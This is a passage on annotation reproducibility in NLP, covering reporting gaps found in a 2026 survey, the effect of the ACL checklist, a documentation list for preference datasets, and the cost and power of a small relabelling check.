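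Researchers often leave out details that others would need to repeat their work. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, examined 2,667 annotation tasks from papers published between 2018 and 2025. It was clear how the researchers recruited annotators for 90 per cent of tasks, but they provided the guidelines for only 34 per cent and information about annotator training for 19 per cent. These figures are approximate because a language model extracted them, and it agreed with a human-checked sample about 80 per cent of the time.

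Rules alone may not fix this. In 2022 the Association for Computational Linguistics introduced a checklist that asks researchers about their data and annotation. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence of a substantial immediate improvement in reporting, which then improved more slowly than it had before the checklist. They suggest that the checklist may have formalised habits that were already spreading.

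Their minimum list covers recruitment, expertise, language proficiency, training, pay, the numbers of annotators and items, labels per item, quality control and access to the guidelines. For subjective tasks they add relevant background such as age, gender, nationality and political orientation, while warning against collecting sensitive details without a good reason. To make replication possible, the documentation of a preference or moral judgment dataset should also include:

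- the result that was supposed to replicate, and the thresholds, with the date on which the developer set them
- the exact wording and screenshots, including any tie option and whether the sides were random
- the number of repeats and of people who did them, the interval, how the developer chose the items, and the match rate with its margin, separately for swapped and unswapped sides
- raw agreement between annotators, a chance-corrected coefficient and the share of each label
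- the same figures for the second wave and the alternative instrument, with dates and recruitment details
- who was excluded and why, and the results with those people included
- any use of AI by annotators, and the model version and prompt for labels that a model produced
- every individual label, with an anonymous annotator number, the session and the layout

The last item matters most because other researchers can use it to recalculate nearly everything else, which they cannot do from a file that contains only majority labels.

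### A cheaper version

An extra 31 per cent is a large expense for a developer who would rather buy new comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that even a small set of repeats is informative, though they consider it an open question how few are enough.

In a small check, 16 annotators could each relabel ten of their own pairs, with the sides swapped in half of the 160 repeats. Another 20 people, recruited separately, would each relabel ten pairs. This comes to 360 labels, or 3.6 per cent of the budget. On the same assumptions as before, the margins of error would be about ten points for the repeats and nine for the new labels.

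The check could easily pay for itself if it exposed a problem that the developer could fix. By the formula used for the threshold, 10,000 labels with a retest agreement of 68 per cent are worth about 3,600 perfectly consistent ones. If a better layout raised agreement to 75 per cent, they would be worth 5,000. Without the better layout, the developer would need about 3,900 more labels to get the same benefit. The developer can't make this saving if the labels are unstable because the answers are equally good.

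*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* suggests a still smaller check, in which annotators relabel a short fixed set at the start of each batch. This could catch a drift in standards before it affects thousands of labels. Annotators will remember the set after a few batches, so the developer should rotate several sets.

The small check would reveal a workforce that mostly guesses, or a new group that hardly ever agrees with the old one. It is too small to distinguish a retest agreement of 65 per cent from one of 75. With 80 repeats in each half, it would also miss most position effects smaller than about 14 points. With only one new label per pair, the developer couldn't tell why the two groups disagreed. The check doesn't involve testing the wording or retraining a reward model. It would also include very few examples of rare topics. If medical questions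 make up 2 per cent of the collection, 160 random repeats will include about three of them, so a developer worried about medical answers should repeat a separate sample of those.
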